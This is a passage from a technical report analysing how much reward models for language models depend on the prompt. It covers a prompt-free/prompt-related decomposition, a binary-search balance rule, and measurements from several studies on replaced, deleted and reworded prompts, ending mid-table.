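The prompt-related part gives the two responses even odds when averaged over prompts, so it can favour one of them only once the prompt is known. The proof is that Z is a fair coin flip for every pair and the probability of W̃ depends only on the pair, so the two labels are independent. A fair coin flip also has the largest entropy a binary label can have.

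Mao and colleagues call this "the optimal solution", but they prove only that it is optimal, not that it is unique. Independence requires only that the average of σ(R) over prompts be uncorrelated, across pairs, with the probability that W̃ is 1. Suppose a dataset has three equally common pairs, for which that probability is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A prompt-related part whose average probabilities for these pairs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6 also makes Z equal to 1 with probability 0.5 overall, and Z is independent of W̃ because the average product, 0.35, equals 0.5 × 0.7. (This counterexample is derived here from their definitions.) Even odds within every pair is a sensible requirement, but the information-theoretic conditions don't imply it, so it has to be added to them.

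With this requirement, the working rule follows in one step. By Theorem 1, F can be a single number t for each pair. Then R(x) = D(x) − t, and substituting this into Theorem 2 gives

E[σ(D(X) − t)] = 1/2.

The left side falls steadily as t rises, so there is exactly one solution.

### Finding the solution by binary search

If all scores lie between r_min and r_max, every gap lies between −(r_max − r_min) and r_max − r_min. When t is at the lower limit, D − t is never negative, so the average is at least 1/2, and when t is at the upper limit, the average is at most 1/2. The solution therefore lies between these limits, and the algorithm repeatedly halves the interval that contains it.

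Suppose the scores range from 0 to 10 and the gaps under three equally weighted prompts are 4, 1 and 1. The search starts with the interval from −10 to 10.

1. At t = 0 the average probability is 0.81, which is above 1/2, so t must be higher.
2. At t = 5 it is 0.10, so t must be lower.
3. At t = 2.5 it is 0.39, so t must be lower.
4. At t = 1.25 it is 0.61, so t must be higher.

After eleven halvings, the interval is less than 0.01 wide and contains the solution, about 1.84. The prompt-related gaps are then 2.16, −0.84 and −0.84, which correspond to probabilities of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.30. These probabilities average to 1/2.

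The search needs no second reward model. With K prompts, the analyst computes 2K scores for each pair, and the rest is repeated arithmetic on the K gaps. Mao and colleagues apply the method while a reward model is still training, to decide which pairs to train on next. The prompts and their weights do not depend on the reward model, so they need to be chosen only once per dataset, but the scores change during training.

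### Comparison with the average over prompts

The analysis of variance would take the plain average of 4, 1 and 1, giving a difference between the response terms, g(y1) − g(y2), of 2. Both methods depend only on gaps, so the arbitrary constant for each prompt doesn't affect either.

The methods always agree for two equally weighted prompts. The condition σ(D1 − t) + σ(D2 − t) = 1 holds only if D1 − t and D2 − t are equal in size and opposite in sign, so t is halfway between the gaps. In the mixed table with gaps of 4 and −2, both methods give 1. They agree whenever the gaps are spread symmetrically around their average, and differ when the distribution is skewed.

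The rule is less sensitive than the average to extreme gaps because σ levels off. Mao and colleagues describe t as a kind of weighted average, and its behaviour can be made more precise. The average minimises the mean squared distance from the gaps, and the median minimises the mean absolute distance. The t that solves the rule minimises the mean of

log cosh((D(X) − t)/2),

as differentiating with respect to t confirms. This function is close to a square for small distances and close to an absolute value for large ones. The rule therefore behaves like the average when the gaps are close together and like the median when they are far apart.

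In the earlier example with a million-point gap on a few rare prompts, the average reward gap is about 999 in favour of the first response. The rule gives −0.998, in favour of the second, which wins on 99.9% of the prompts. The rule better summarises which response usually wins. But if the scores are used as training rewards, the million-point gap still matters on the rare prompts, and a summary that nearly ignores it could mislead.

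Levelling off also makes the split depend on the scale of the rewards. If all the scores double, the gaps become 8, 2 and 2, and t rises from 1.84 to 3.08 rather than to 3.68. If the scores are ten times as large, the gaps are 40, 10 and 10, and t is 11.1, barely above the median of 10, while the average is 20. S does not change in either case. Because gaps tend to widen during Bradley-Terry training, the prompt-free part measured by this rule can shrink relative to the average gap even if all the gaps grow by the same factor.

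The rule also doesn't produce variance shares. With the average, the squared prompt-free gap is 4 and the mean squared remainder is 2. These add up to 6, the mean square of the gaps 4, 1 and 1, so S for this pair alone is 4/6, or 0.67. With the rule, the two terms are 3.38 and 2.03, which add up to only 5.41. The remainders average 0.16 instead of 0, so a cross term accounts for the difference. An analyst reporting a share should use the average or state how they handled the cross term.

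### How much weight the original prompt gets

The rule averages over P(x given y1, y2), with weights from Bayes' rule, as for single responses. Mao and colleagues sample prompts from P(x) and weight each one by the probability of generating both responses from it. If the language model generated the two responses independently, this weight is the product of their probabilities given the prompt.

Using a pair of responses concentrates the weight even more heavily on the original prompt. For two responses like the 200-token one in the earlier example, the ratio rises from 190 million to its square, about 36 quadrillion. With the exact weights, almost any reward gap would then count as entirely prompt-free.

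When the generation probabilities are unavailable, the split depends on the fixed weight p that the original prompt gets instead. Suppose the gap of 4 occurs under the original prompt and the gaps of 1 under two others:

| Weight p on the original prompt | Weighted average gap | Prompt-free gap t | Prompt-related gap under the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.00 | 1.84 | 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
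| 0.9 | 3.70 | 3.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The scores are the same in every row, yet more than half of the original gap counts as prompt-related with equal weights, while only a twentieth does at p = 0.9. Mao and colleagues defend the pessimistic choice of p = 1, arguing that no other prompt is then available to confirm that the preference depends on the prompt. This choice suits training, where the aim is to avoid spurious preferences, but when used for measurement it gives the same result for a reward model that matches answers to prompts perfectly as for one that ignores prompts. Any report of a prompt-free gap should therefore state the value of p, and preferably give results for several values.

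The published formula for the fixed-weight version mistakenly omits −t from the terms for the other prompts. The binary search algorithm correctly subtracts t under every prompt. In the example with p = 0.9, the formula as published would give 4.10, which is larger than any of the three gaps.

### Responses that occur in several pairs

Theorem 1 assumes that every response has its own prompt-free reward, so the prompt-free gap between two responses should be the difference between two such rewards. The search solves for each pair separately, and nothing in it enforces this. Consider three responses, A, B and C, under three equally weighted prompts:

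| Pair | Gaps under the three prompts | Average | Prompt-free gap t |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.84 |
| B over C | 1, 1, 4 | 2 | 1.84 |
| A over C | 5, 2, 5 | 4 | 4.16 |

Under each prompt, the gap between A and C is necessarily the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps. The average gaps also add up, since 2 + 2 = 4. The solutions to the rule do not add up, because 1.84 + 1.84 = 3.68, while the solution for A and C is 4.16. Therefore, no set of prompt-free rewards for A, B and C can reproduce all three solutions.

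The proof of Theorem 2 has a gap, because it shows that each pair has a suitable t but not that the values for different pairs are compatible. (The table gives a counterexample constructed for this report; Mao and colleagues do not discuss the case.) The theorem holds as stated if each response occurs in only one pair, as is usual in preference datasets. One can then give y1 a prompt-free reward of t/2 and y2 a reward of −t/2, and no other pair constrains them. The theorem also holds when responses recur, if the comparisons form no closed loop.

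Loops arise when raters rank three or more responses to a prompt and the developers train on every pair from the ranking. The prompt-free gaps can still summarize each pair separately, but they can't be read as differences on a single scale of response quality. Averaging the reward gaps over prompts avoids this problem if all pairs use the same prompt weights. Weights based on generation probabilities differ from pair to pair, so the averaged gaps around a loop may not sum to zero.

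### Multiplicative rewards and excluded models

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a real reward model need not be built as a sum of a prompt-free and a prompt-related part. Some additive split always exists, because R can be defined as whatever remains after subtracting F, but the two parts may not correspond to separate causes of the score.

Mao and colleagues tested the split with an artificial reward that multiplies two factors. The prompt-free factor was the length of the response divided by the average length. The prompt-related factor was 1.0 for the better response under a given prompt, 0.1 for the worse one and 0.5 for each if they were about equal, plus random noise. The prompts and responses followed the distribution of SHP, a public preference dataset. Most pairs in which the chosen response was shorter received low prompt-free gaps, as they should under a reward biased towards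 length, but some did not. They conclude that the split is imprecise in this case but still good enough to pick out pairs that counteract the bias.

An example shows where the imprecision comes from. Suppose y1 has half the average length and y2 has one and a half times the average. Ignoring noise, the gap is 0.5 × 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 under a prompt that favours y1, and 0.5 × 0.1 − 1.5 × 1.0 = −1.45 under one that favours y2. With equal weights, t is −0.55, which has the same sign as the difference between the length factors, −1, but a different size. The prompt-related gaps are ±0.90, and they would double if both responses were twice as long. Length therefore affects both parts, so subtracting the prompt-free gap would not remove the effect of length.

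The method applies to reward models that score one response at a time. Mao and colleagues exclude generative judges, which are language models that read the prompt and both responses together and indicate a preference through the probability of a particular token. Such judges may rely less on prompt-free preferences because they process all three texts together, but their preference can change with the order of the responses, so it does not provide a score for each one. Averaging over both orders may avoid this problem if the order effect is constant. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first, and the true gap is 1. The log-odds for y1 are 1.5 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so their average is the true gap of 1, and the balance rule needs only this gap. An order effect that varies with the prompt or the responses would not cancel as neatly.

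They also exclude the implicit rewards of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The implicit reward is proportional to log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the log of the factor by which training has changed the response's probability. Mao and colleagues warn that this reward can be very unstable for a response paired with a prompt it was not written for. The log ratio is a sum over tokens, so a shift of 0.05 per token changes it by 10 for a 200-token response. An average over mismatched prompts could then reflect this instability instead of a preference.

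## What measurements of existing reward models show

Researchers have tested whether reward models use the prompt by replacing it, deleting it, or rewriting it so that a different response becomes the right one. Some results concern score levels and others concern reward gaps between responses, which explains much of the apparent conflict among them. For example, a reward model can score a response far lower under a wrong prompt, yet pick responses that are almost as good when the prompt is missing.

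### Score levels under replaced prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the most detailed test. They used the 519 prompts in the validation set of HelpSteer2, a public collection of responses with human helpfulness ratings, and the two responses to each prompt. They scored every response under its own prompt, four random prompts from the same set, three prompts that ask for something related but different, and three paraphrases of its own prompt. A language model wrote the related prompts and the paraphrases.

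The table gives the mismatch penalty and the average size of the score change under a paraphrase for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Both are in standard deviations of each model's scores under the original prompts.

| Reward model | Penalty, random prompts | Penalty, related tasks | Change under a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 2.16 | 0.18 |
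| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 3.60 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 1.90 | 0.17 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 2.16 | 0.20 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 1.77 | 0.12 |

For five of the six models, replacing a response's prompt with a random one lowers its score by more than three standard deviations, which would put a typical response below nearly all the correctly matched ones. The drop is much smaller for Tulu-3, but 88% of responses still score higher under their own prompt than under any of the four random ones, compared with 20% expected by chance. For the other models, the figure is 94% to 99%.

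These penalties measure interaction. The response term cancels because the response stays the same, and the prompt term cancels on average because the random prompts come from the same set as the originals. What remains is the average interaction term of a response with its own prompt, minus its average with other prompts. (This follows from the four-term decomposition; Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do not derive it.)

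The prompt term need not cancel for related tasks, because those prompts are new and a model may give lower scores to any response that follows them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked this by putting the same polite, empty reply after every prompt. The original prompt scored highest about as often as chance predicts when compared with random prompts. When compared with the three related tasks, where chance is 25%, it scored highest 43% of the time for DPA and 47% for the Skywork model built on Llama. Part of these two models' related-task penalty therefore does not depend on how well the response fits the prompt.

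The penalty depends on the replacement prompt's request. On subsets of 170 to 199 prompts, the penalty was 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations when the replacement was a sub-question of the original, and 0.7 to 1.2 when it was a larger question that included the original. Similar wording made little difference. The four prompts with the most similar wording had penalties between 1.2 and 3.4 standard deviations, not far from those of random prompts. Model size does not predict the penalty. On the older HelpSteer dataset, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward had a penalty of 1.99 and Qwen2.5-CascadeRL-RM-72B had one of 3.79, while the six smaller models ranged from 1.19 to 3.95.

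In the crossed fit of all these scores, the effect of matching a response with its own prompt was 4 to 18 times the response effect. Changing which wrong prompt a response was paired with moved its score about as much as changing the response did. Neither comparison gives S, because both include shifts that siblings share.

### Reward gaps under replaced prompts

Mao and colleagues instead measured the gap between the rewards given to two responses to the same prompt. When they replaced the prompt with random ones, the gaps from QRM-Llama3-8B stayed centred on their original values. The response pairs came from two of the datasets used to train the model, and the random prompts came from the same dataset as the pair.

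Their plot shows the mean and standard deviation of these gaps, but they do not report the response share of the variance, which the mean alone does not determine. For a single pair whose gap has mean M and standard deviation s over prompts, the response share is M²/(M² + s²). If the gap averages 3, the share is 0.9 when s is 1 and 0.5 when s is 3. The model had also trained on these pairs, so it may have learned a fixed score for some of the responses. If so, the gaps between new responses could vary more across prompts.

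The gaps can stay stable despite the large mismatch penalties because a drop that siblings share cancels out of the gap between them. For each model, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also estimated a within-prompt slope, which relates differences in score between siblings to differences in human rating. A slope of 0.40 means that a response rated one standard deviation above its sibling scores 0.40 standard deviations higher on average. If a reward model had no interaction between siblings and prompts, the slope would be the same under every prompt.

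| Reward model | HelpSteer2, own prompt | HelpSteer2, random prompts | HelpSteer, own prompt | HelpSteer, random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
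| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

On HelpSteer2, Tulu-3 keeps about three quarters of its slope under random prompts, similar to what Mao and colleagues found for QRM-Llama3-8B. The other five models keep between an eighth and a third. The response term is an average over prompts, so the slope under random prompts approximates how closely that term alone follows the human ratings. For most of these models it follows them only weakly, so most of the agreement with raters depends on the prompt.

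On HelpSteer, three models have negative slopes under random prompts, with confidence intervals entirely below zero, so they tend to give the lower-rated sibling the higher score. One possible explanation is that good answers are more specific. Suppose a specific answer scores 8 under its own prompt and a vague one scores 6. Under an unrelated prompt, the specific answer is off topic and falls to −3, while the vague one, which would partly fit any prompt, falls only to −1. The scores fall by 9 on average, and the specific answer goes from 2 points ahead to 2 points behind. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not test this explanation.

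It is also unclear why the two datasets differ. HelpSteer has four responses to each of the 378 prompts in the experiment, with one rater per response, while HelpSteer2 averages three raters. The responses also come from different sources and the raters from different populations, and the experiment cannot separate these factors. ArmoRM and DPA, which keep the largest positive slopes on HelpSteer, are the only two models whose documentation lists it as training data, so training on similar responses may have increased their slopes.

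Changing the spread of scores used as the unit changes the sizes of the slopes but not their signs, so the negative slopes are good evidence that reward gaps in these three models depend on the prompt. They do not show whether the gaps change in the right way between two sensible requests. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski drew random prompts separately for each response, so siblings were usually scored with different prompts. This doesn't bias the slopes, because the draws did not depend on the ratings, but it means S can't be calculated from these scores, since that requires scoring every sibling with the same set of prompts.

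### The end-of-sequence marker

These numbers depend on a special marker that the chat formats of five of the six models put at the end of the response. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left it out, the random-prompt penalty fell from 3.16 to 0.51 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM, and from 3.64 to 0.68 for ArmoRM, but only from 3.60 to 2.22 for the Llama-based Skywork model. Omitting the marker at the start of the text changed each penalty by at most 0.12.

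This is probably because a reward model computes its score from the network's state at the last token. If that token was always the end marker during training, the final layer learned to compute scores from the state at that marker, not at the last word of an answer. An analyst who left out the marker would still get plausible-looking scores and could easily conclude that URM hardly distinguishes a right prompt from a wrong one.

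### Deleting the question

Deleting a prompt is a different test from replacing it, because a missing prompt does not conflict with the response. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared the two tests on mathematics problems. It used reward models that estimate the probability that a solution is correct, trained on labels of right and wrong instead of Bradley-Terry comparisons. A language model wrote N solutions to each problem, and Xu and colleagues measured how often the solution with the highest reward score was correct.

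The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over four mathematics benchmarks. N is 16 for the Skywork models and 8 for the two Llama models. One Llama model learned from final answers (outcome) and the other from labels on each step (process).

| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork-o1, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
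| Llama-3.1-8B, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters little when reward models select answers. Without seeing it, the Llama models keep 71% and 77% of the accuracy gain from selection. The Skywork models keep an even larger share, but their total gain is only 2 to 3 points, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably noise. On the 500-problem benchmark, a single accuracy near 85% has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

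The last column is evidence against taking this conclusion to mean that the ranking of the solutions depends on the solutions alone. If it did, a wrong question would not change which solution scores highest, and accuracy would stay the same. Instead, selection with the Llama models becomes slightly worse than no selection. S would therefore have to be well below 1 on a table that crossed these solutions with other problems' questions.

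Both results make sense if the reward model reconstructs the question from the solution. A worked solution usually restates the quantities and what it is solving for, so deleting the question removes little information, while a wrong question adds information that conflicts with every candidate solution. Changing only the numbers in a question affected the smaller Skywork model's scores even more than substituting a different question did, most clearly on grade-school problems. This would not happen if the scores did not depend on the question. The deletion test therefore measures how much of the prompt can be recovered from the response, which is probably much more for a mathematical solution than for a one-line answer.

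Xu and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between the scores of up to 32 solutions with and without the question. This resembles the covariance formula for S, but with an empty prompt in place of a second real one. The correlation was higher when they removed the question than when they replaced it with a wrong one.

### Cutting the conversation and measuring attention

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of dialogues with human preferences. They then deleted increasing amounts of the conversation that preceded each final response. The model agreed with the human choice on 72.0% of validation pairs with the whole conversation, 71.9% with half of the preceding text removed, 68.5% with 90% removed and 61.8% with 97% removed.

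Dou and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut in which the reward model relies mainly on the response. But the deletions started from the beginning of the conversation, and they also found that the relevant text tends to be near the end. The last tenth of a long dialogue often contains the user's final question. Increasing the deletion from 90% to 97% removed only another 7% of the text, but lowered accuracy by almost twice as many points as deleting the first 90%. The remaining accuracy of 61.8% is well above chance, so the model still ranks some pairs correctly with almost no prompt. That need not be a fault, because one of two responses may simply be better written.

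Pairwise accuracy depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, so it can stay high even when the scores themselves change considerably. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left out only the assistant's earlier turns, scores changed by an average of 0.28 to 1.40 standard deviations, depending on the model.

Dou and colleagues also measured the models' attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to a transformer's state at another position. At the final token, from which the model computes the reward, the prior conversation received between 5% and 22% of the weight, depending on the layer. They consider this insufficient.

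The attention evidence is weaker than the deletion test. In the reported figures, the response received only 6% to 20% of the attention weight, and in six of the seven groups of layers the conversation received at least as much as the response. Most of the weight went to special markers, including one between the conversation and the response. The network computes its state at that marker from everything before it, so attention to the marker may well carry information about the prompt. The response tokens can also carry such information, since their states depend on the conversation too.

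Dou and colleagues also report that the model attends more to the conversation in pairs it judges correctly. But the attention weights they plot add up to about 1 over the ten segments of the conversation for both correct and incorrect judgements, so the weights show where attention falls within the conversation, not how much the conversation receives in total.

In a few hand-edited examples, Dou and colleagues changed key parts of a conversation so that a good response no longer suited it. The reward stayed high, going from 2.87 to 2.95 in the case they illustrate. However, a Bradley-Terry model's scores under two prompts can differ by an arbitrary constant, so an informative test would check whether the response still scores higher than an alternative that suits the edited conversation.

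### Prompts that call for different responses

*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind, using pairs of instructions that look alike but need different answers, such as one question about the primary colours in subtractive colour models and another about those in additive models. Given one instruction and both answers, reward models based on LLaMa-7B scored the right answer higher 53.6% of the time. Given one answer and both instructions, they scored the right instruction higher 49.4% of the time. Chance is 50% for both, and a majority vote of three of the researchers on 100 examples reached 82.8% and 81.7%.

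The second comparison is between scores under different prompts. Bradley-Terry training leaves this comparison undetermined, because adding a constant to every score under one prompt doesn't change the loss, so a low result there is less surprising. Shen and colleagues report only the two separate comparisons. Scoring both answers under both instructions would have given the interaction contrast, in which the per-prompt constants cancel.

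The result is mainly of historical interest. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's 2026 experiment, 88% to 98% of responses scored higher under their own prompt than under each of the four prompts closest in meaning. This range is not strictly comparable with Shen and colleagues' figure, because the nearest prompts in a set of 519 may be less alike than the pairs that Shen and colleagues selected.

Later tests use responses that are all reasonable answers to the same basic request. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gave language-model judges a written criterion for choosing between two responses. Accuracy was 26% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the criterion conflicted with the judge's own preference than when the two agreed. Both models are now old, and neither is a reward model in the sense used here, but the result shows that their default preferences persisted despite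 explicit instructions.

*RMGAP* is the closest to the crossed tables of sibling responses described earlier. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses and four matching requests, with each request worded three ways. The best of 24 reward models scored the intended response higher in 69.97% of pairwise comparisons. The highest accuracy for picking the intended response out of all four was 49.27%.

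A reward model that ignores the prompt would score exactly 50% and 25%, apart from ties. Take two responses and the two requests written for them. Such a model ranks the same response first both times, so it is right once and wrong once. Now suppose that a fraction u of such pairs changes order in the intended direction and a fraction v changes in the opposite direction. Pairwise accuracy is then

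1/2 + (u − v)/2.

*RMGAP* does not contain this derivation. At an accuracy of 69.97%, u − v is 0.40, so at least 40% of pairs reverse as intended. If the gaps were Gaussian, the correlation between the gaps under the two requests would then be at most 0.31. Tulu-3's reward model has an accuracy of 62.68%, so at least 25% of pairs reverse, and the correlation would be at most 0.70 under the same assumption. A language model that the Tulu-3 team trained with DPO reached 55.38% when *RMGAP* used the model's implicit rewards, so the lower bound on reversals is only 11%.

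These are large effects of the prompt on reward gaps, in the intended direction. A strong response term is still possible, since the best model fails to pick the intended response about half the time. Some of these failures may come from the benchmark, because language models wrote the requests and people inspected only a fifth of the items. The requests were also designed to reverse preferences, so the limits of 0.31 and 0.70 do not apply to everyday use.

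Tulu-3 has both the smallest mismatch penalty of the six models above and the lowest accuracy of the five scalar reward models in *RMGAP*'s main results. The two measures do not otherwise agree. URM and the newer Skywork model have smaller penalties than the older Llama-based Skywork model, yet both do better on *RMGAP*. A model with a large penalty can recognise an irrelevant answer, which is easier than choosing between two relevant ones.

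None of these studies reports S for a fully crossed table of sibling responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report a column headed "Share S", but it gives the fraction of score variance between prompts, which is a different quantity. Computing S would take little extra work with *RMGAP*, which already has to score four responses under all twelve prompt wordings to find which response a reward model ranks first under each request. This gives 1,097 complete tables and 52,656 scores per model. Comparing the three wordings of each request would also show how much of the interaction comes from phrasing alone.

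## The prompt term and comparisons across prompts

The prompt term a(x) cancels when developers compare responses to the same prompt, but not when they compare scores across prompts. Suppose a developer keeps the two highest-scoring answers from the table where the child's request has scores of 6 and 2 and the botanist's has 1 and 3. Those answers score 6 and 3, and each suits its reader. Adding 3 points to both of the child's scores raises them to 9 and 5, so the developer keeps both of the child's answers, including the unsuitable one, and neither of the botanist's.

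| Use of the scores | Effect of adding a constant to all scores under one prompt |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two responses to one prompt | None |
| Best-of-N sampling | None |
| Comparing language models' average scores on the same prompts | None, because all the averages move equally |
| Comparing language models' average scores on different prompts | Can change the ranking |
| Keeping the top fraction of responses to many prompts | Can change which responses stay |
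| Accepting every response above one threshold | Can change which responses pass |

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested comparisons across different prompts by randomly assigning one of four prompt sets to each of five language models, twenty times. Depending on the reward model, the ranking of the language models differed from their ranking on all the prompts in 0 to 12 of the twenty assignments.

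### What the between-prompt share measures

The between-prompt variance share is the fraction of score variance that lies between prompts when each response appears with its own prompt. If B is the variance of the prompts' expected scores and W is the average variance within a prompt, the share is B/(B + W). Statisticians call this an intraclass correlation, and it equals the correlation between the scores of two random responses to the same prompt.

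B is not the variance of a(x), because each prompt has its own responses. Averaging the four-term decomposition over the responses to prompt x gives

m + a(x) + ḡ(x) + h̄(x),

where ḡ(x) and h̄(x) are the averages of g and h over those responses. B is the variance of the whole sum. (This is a short derivation from the definitions.) A bonus for being on topic adds nothing to B if it is the same for every prompt, but it does if some prompts have better-matched responses than others.

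Suppose a reward model ignores the prompt, so a(x) is zero everywhere. Two answers to an easy question score 8 and 6, and two answers to a hard one score 3 and 1. The prompt means are 7 and 2, with a variance of 12.5, and the variance within each prompt is 2. Subtracting the sampling variance of a two-response mean, 2/2 = 1, gives B = 11.5. The share is then 11.5/13.5, or 0.85, even though the model has no prompt term.

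On HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found shares of 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models, while human helpfulness ratings of the same responses had a share of −0.01 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.10). They then replaced every prompt with one generic instruction. This makes the prompt term the same for all responses, so any remaining clustering must come from the responses.

| Reward model | Share, own prompts | Share, generic instruction | Correlation between the two sets of prompt means |
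|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

Similar shares can come from different patterns of clustering. For Tulu-3, mostly the same prompts have high averages in both conditions, so the responses probably account for much of the original clustering. The older Skywork model's share is almost the same under the generic instruction, but its averages hardly correlate between conditions, so the responses cluster differently.

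The share also depends on choices unrelated to quality. Adding c(x) to the scores can move the share to any value in [0, 1), and Bradley-Terry training does not constrain c(x). Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained five Bradley-Terry models on the same pairs, changing only the random seed, and the shares ranged from 0.46 to 0.64. For five models trained on ratings, which do constrain the prompt means, the range was only 0.29 to 0.35. Transforming the scores can also change the share, even when their order is preserved. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge, the share was 0.32 on the expected rating and 0.46 on ranks.

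### Predicting a prompt's average reward

A prompt's average reward is partly predictable from the prompt, even though within-prompt comparisons do not constrain c(x). In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, five language models each generated 32 responses per prompt for 4,000 prompts on chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. For each language model, a linear predictor estimated the average reward from an embedding of the prompt alone. On held-out prompts, it explained 46% to 59% of the variance for one Bradley-Terry reward model, 29% to 45% for a second and 22% to 44% for a third.

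This success comes partly from telling the four categories apart. Within mathematics, the predictors explained 19% to 34% of the variance for the most predictable reward model, but for another model, they sometimes did worse than guessing the average. The proposed explanations are openly speculative. Training on many prompts with few responses each may push a reward model towards using a single scale across prompts, and some responses, such as refusals, may score low under any prompt.

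The predictions are useful for routing, which sends each prompt to the language model with the highest expected reward after a deduction for cost. Routing gave better rewards for the same cost than using one language model throughout. But all the candidates answer the same prompt, so a(x) cancels here too, even if it is unpredictable. The predictors use ridge regression, whose predictions are linear in the training targets. If they all train on the same prompts with the same settings, adding any c(x) to the rewards shifts every language model's prediction for a new prompt by the same amount (derived here from the ridge formula). Successful routing is therefore evidence of predictable differences between language models, but not of a predictable prompt term.

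### Subtracting a reference mean

Reference centring removes arbitrary constants by generating extra responses to each prompt, averaging their scores, and subtracting this average from the score of every candidate response. The order of the candidates within a prompt stays the same.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. For each prompt, two small language models each wrote six reference responses. The researchers kept the top 30% of the 1,512 candidates, or 454 responses, once by raw score and once by centred score. On the 0-to-4 helpfulness scale, random selection averages 2.83 and a perfect selection would average 3.73. Selecting by raw score gave averages of 3.20 to 3.33, and centring lowered the average for all six reward models.

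| Reward model | Kept responses replaced | Mean rating, added responses | Mean rating, removed responses | Change in kept mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.333 (−0.430 to −0.229) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.264 (−0.379 to −0.174) |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.148 (−0.253 to −0.079) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.128 (−0.216 to −0.068) |
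| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.150 (−0.225 to −0.073) |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.066 (−0.134 to −0.018) |

The four-term decomposition suggests why. The centred score is

g(y) + h(x, y) − [average of g + h over the references for x].

Centring removes the prompt term and any constant c(x), but it also counts the quality of the references against the candidates. Questions that are hard for the language models that wrote the candidates are probably also hard for those that wrote the references. Centring then gives a mediocre answer to a hard question about the same score as a good answer to an easy one. Human raters do distinguish these prompts on HelpSteer, where their ratings have a between-prompt share of 0.26. After centring, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 kept responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated candidates.

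The raw prompt means contain useful information, even in models whose training did not constrain them. Across HelpSteer prompts, they correlate with the mean human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When the generic instruction replaces the prompt, these correlations fall to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the information depends on the reward model having the prompt as input.

The size of the loss depends on which model writes the references. With six references from a third language model, Phi-3.5-mini, the loss ranged from 0.02 to 0.26 points. Centring mostly lowered performance on other tasks too. It reduced compliance with checkable instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models, and it reduced the content recall of selected news summaries for five of the six, clearly for four of them. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used held-out HelpSteer ratings to choose what fraction of the reference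 mean to subtract, the best fraction was zero for five models. For Tulu-3 it was zero on one half of the prompts and a tenth on the other.

### Training on prompt means

If prompt means help with selection, a reward model should select better when it learns the correct ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same model. One learned the correct mean rating of each prompt, one learned means shuffled among prompts, and one learned only the rating differences within each prompt, with no mean term in its loss. They trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, using five random seeds per version, at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

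The table gives the mean helpfulness of the top 30% of responses to 1,123 held-out prompts. The intervals are adjusted for the two comparisons at each size.

| Size | Correct means | Shuffled means | No mean term | Correct minus shuffled | Correct minus none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
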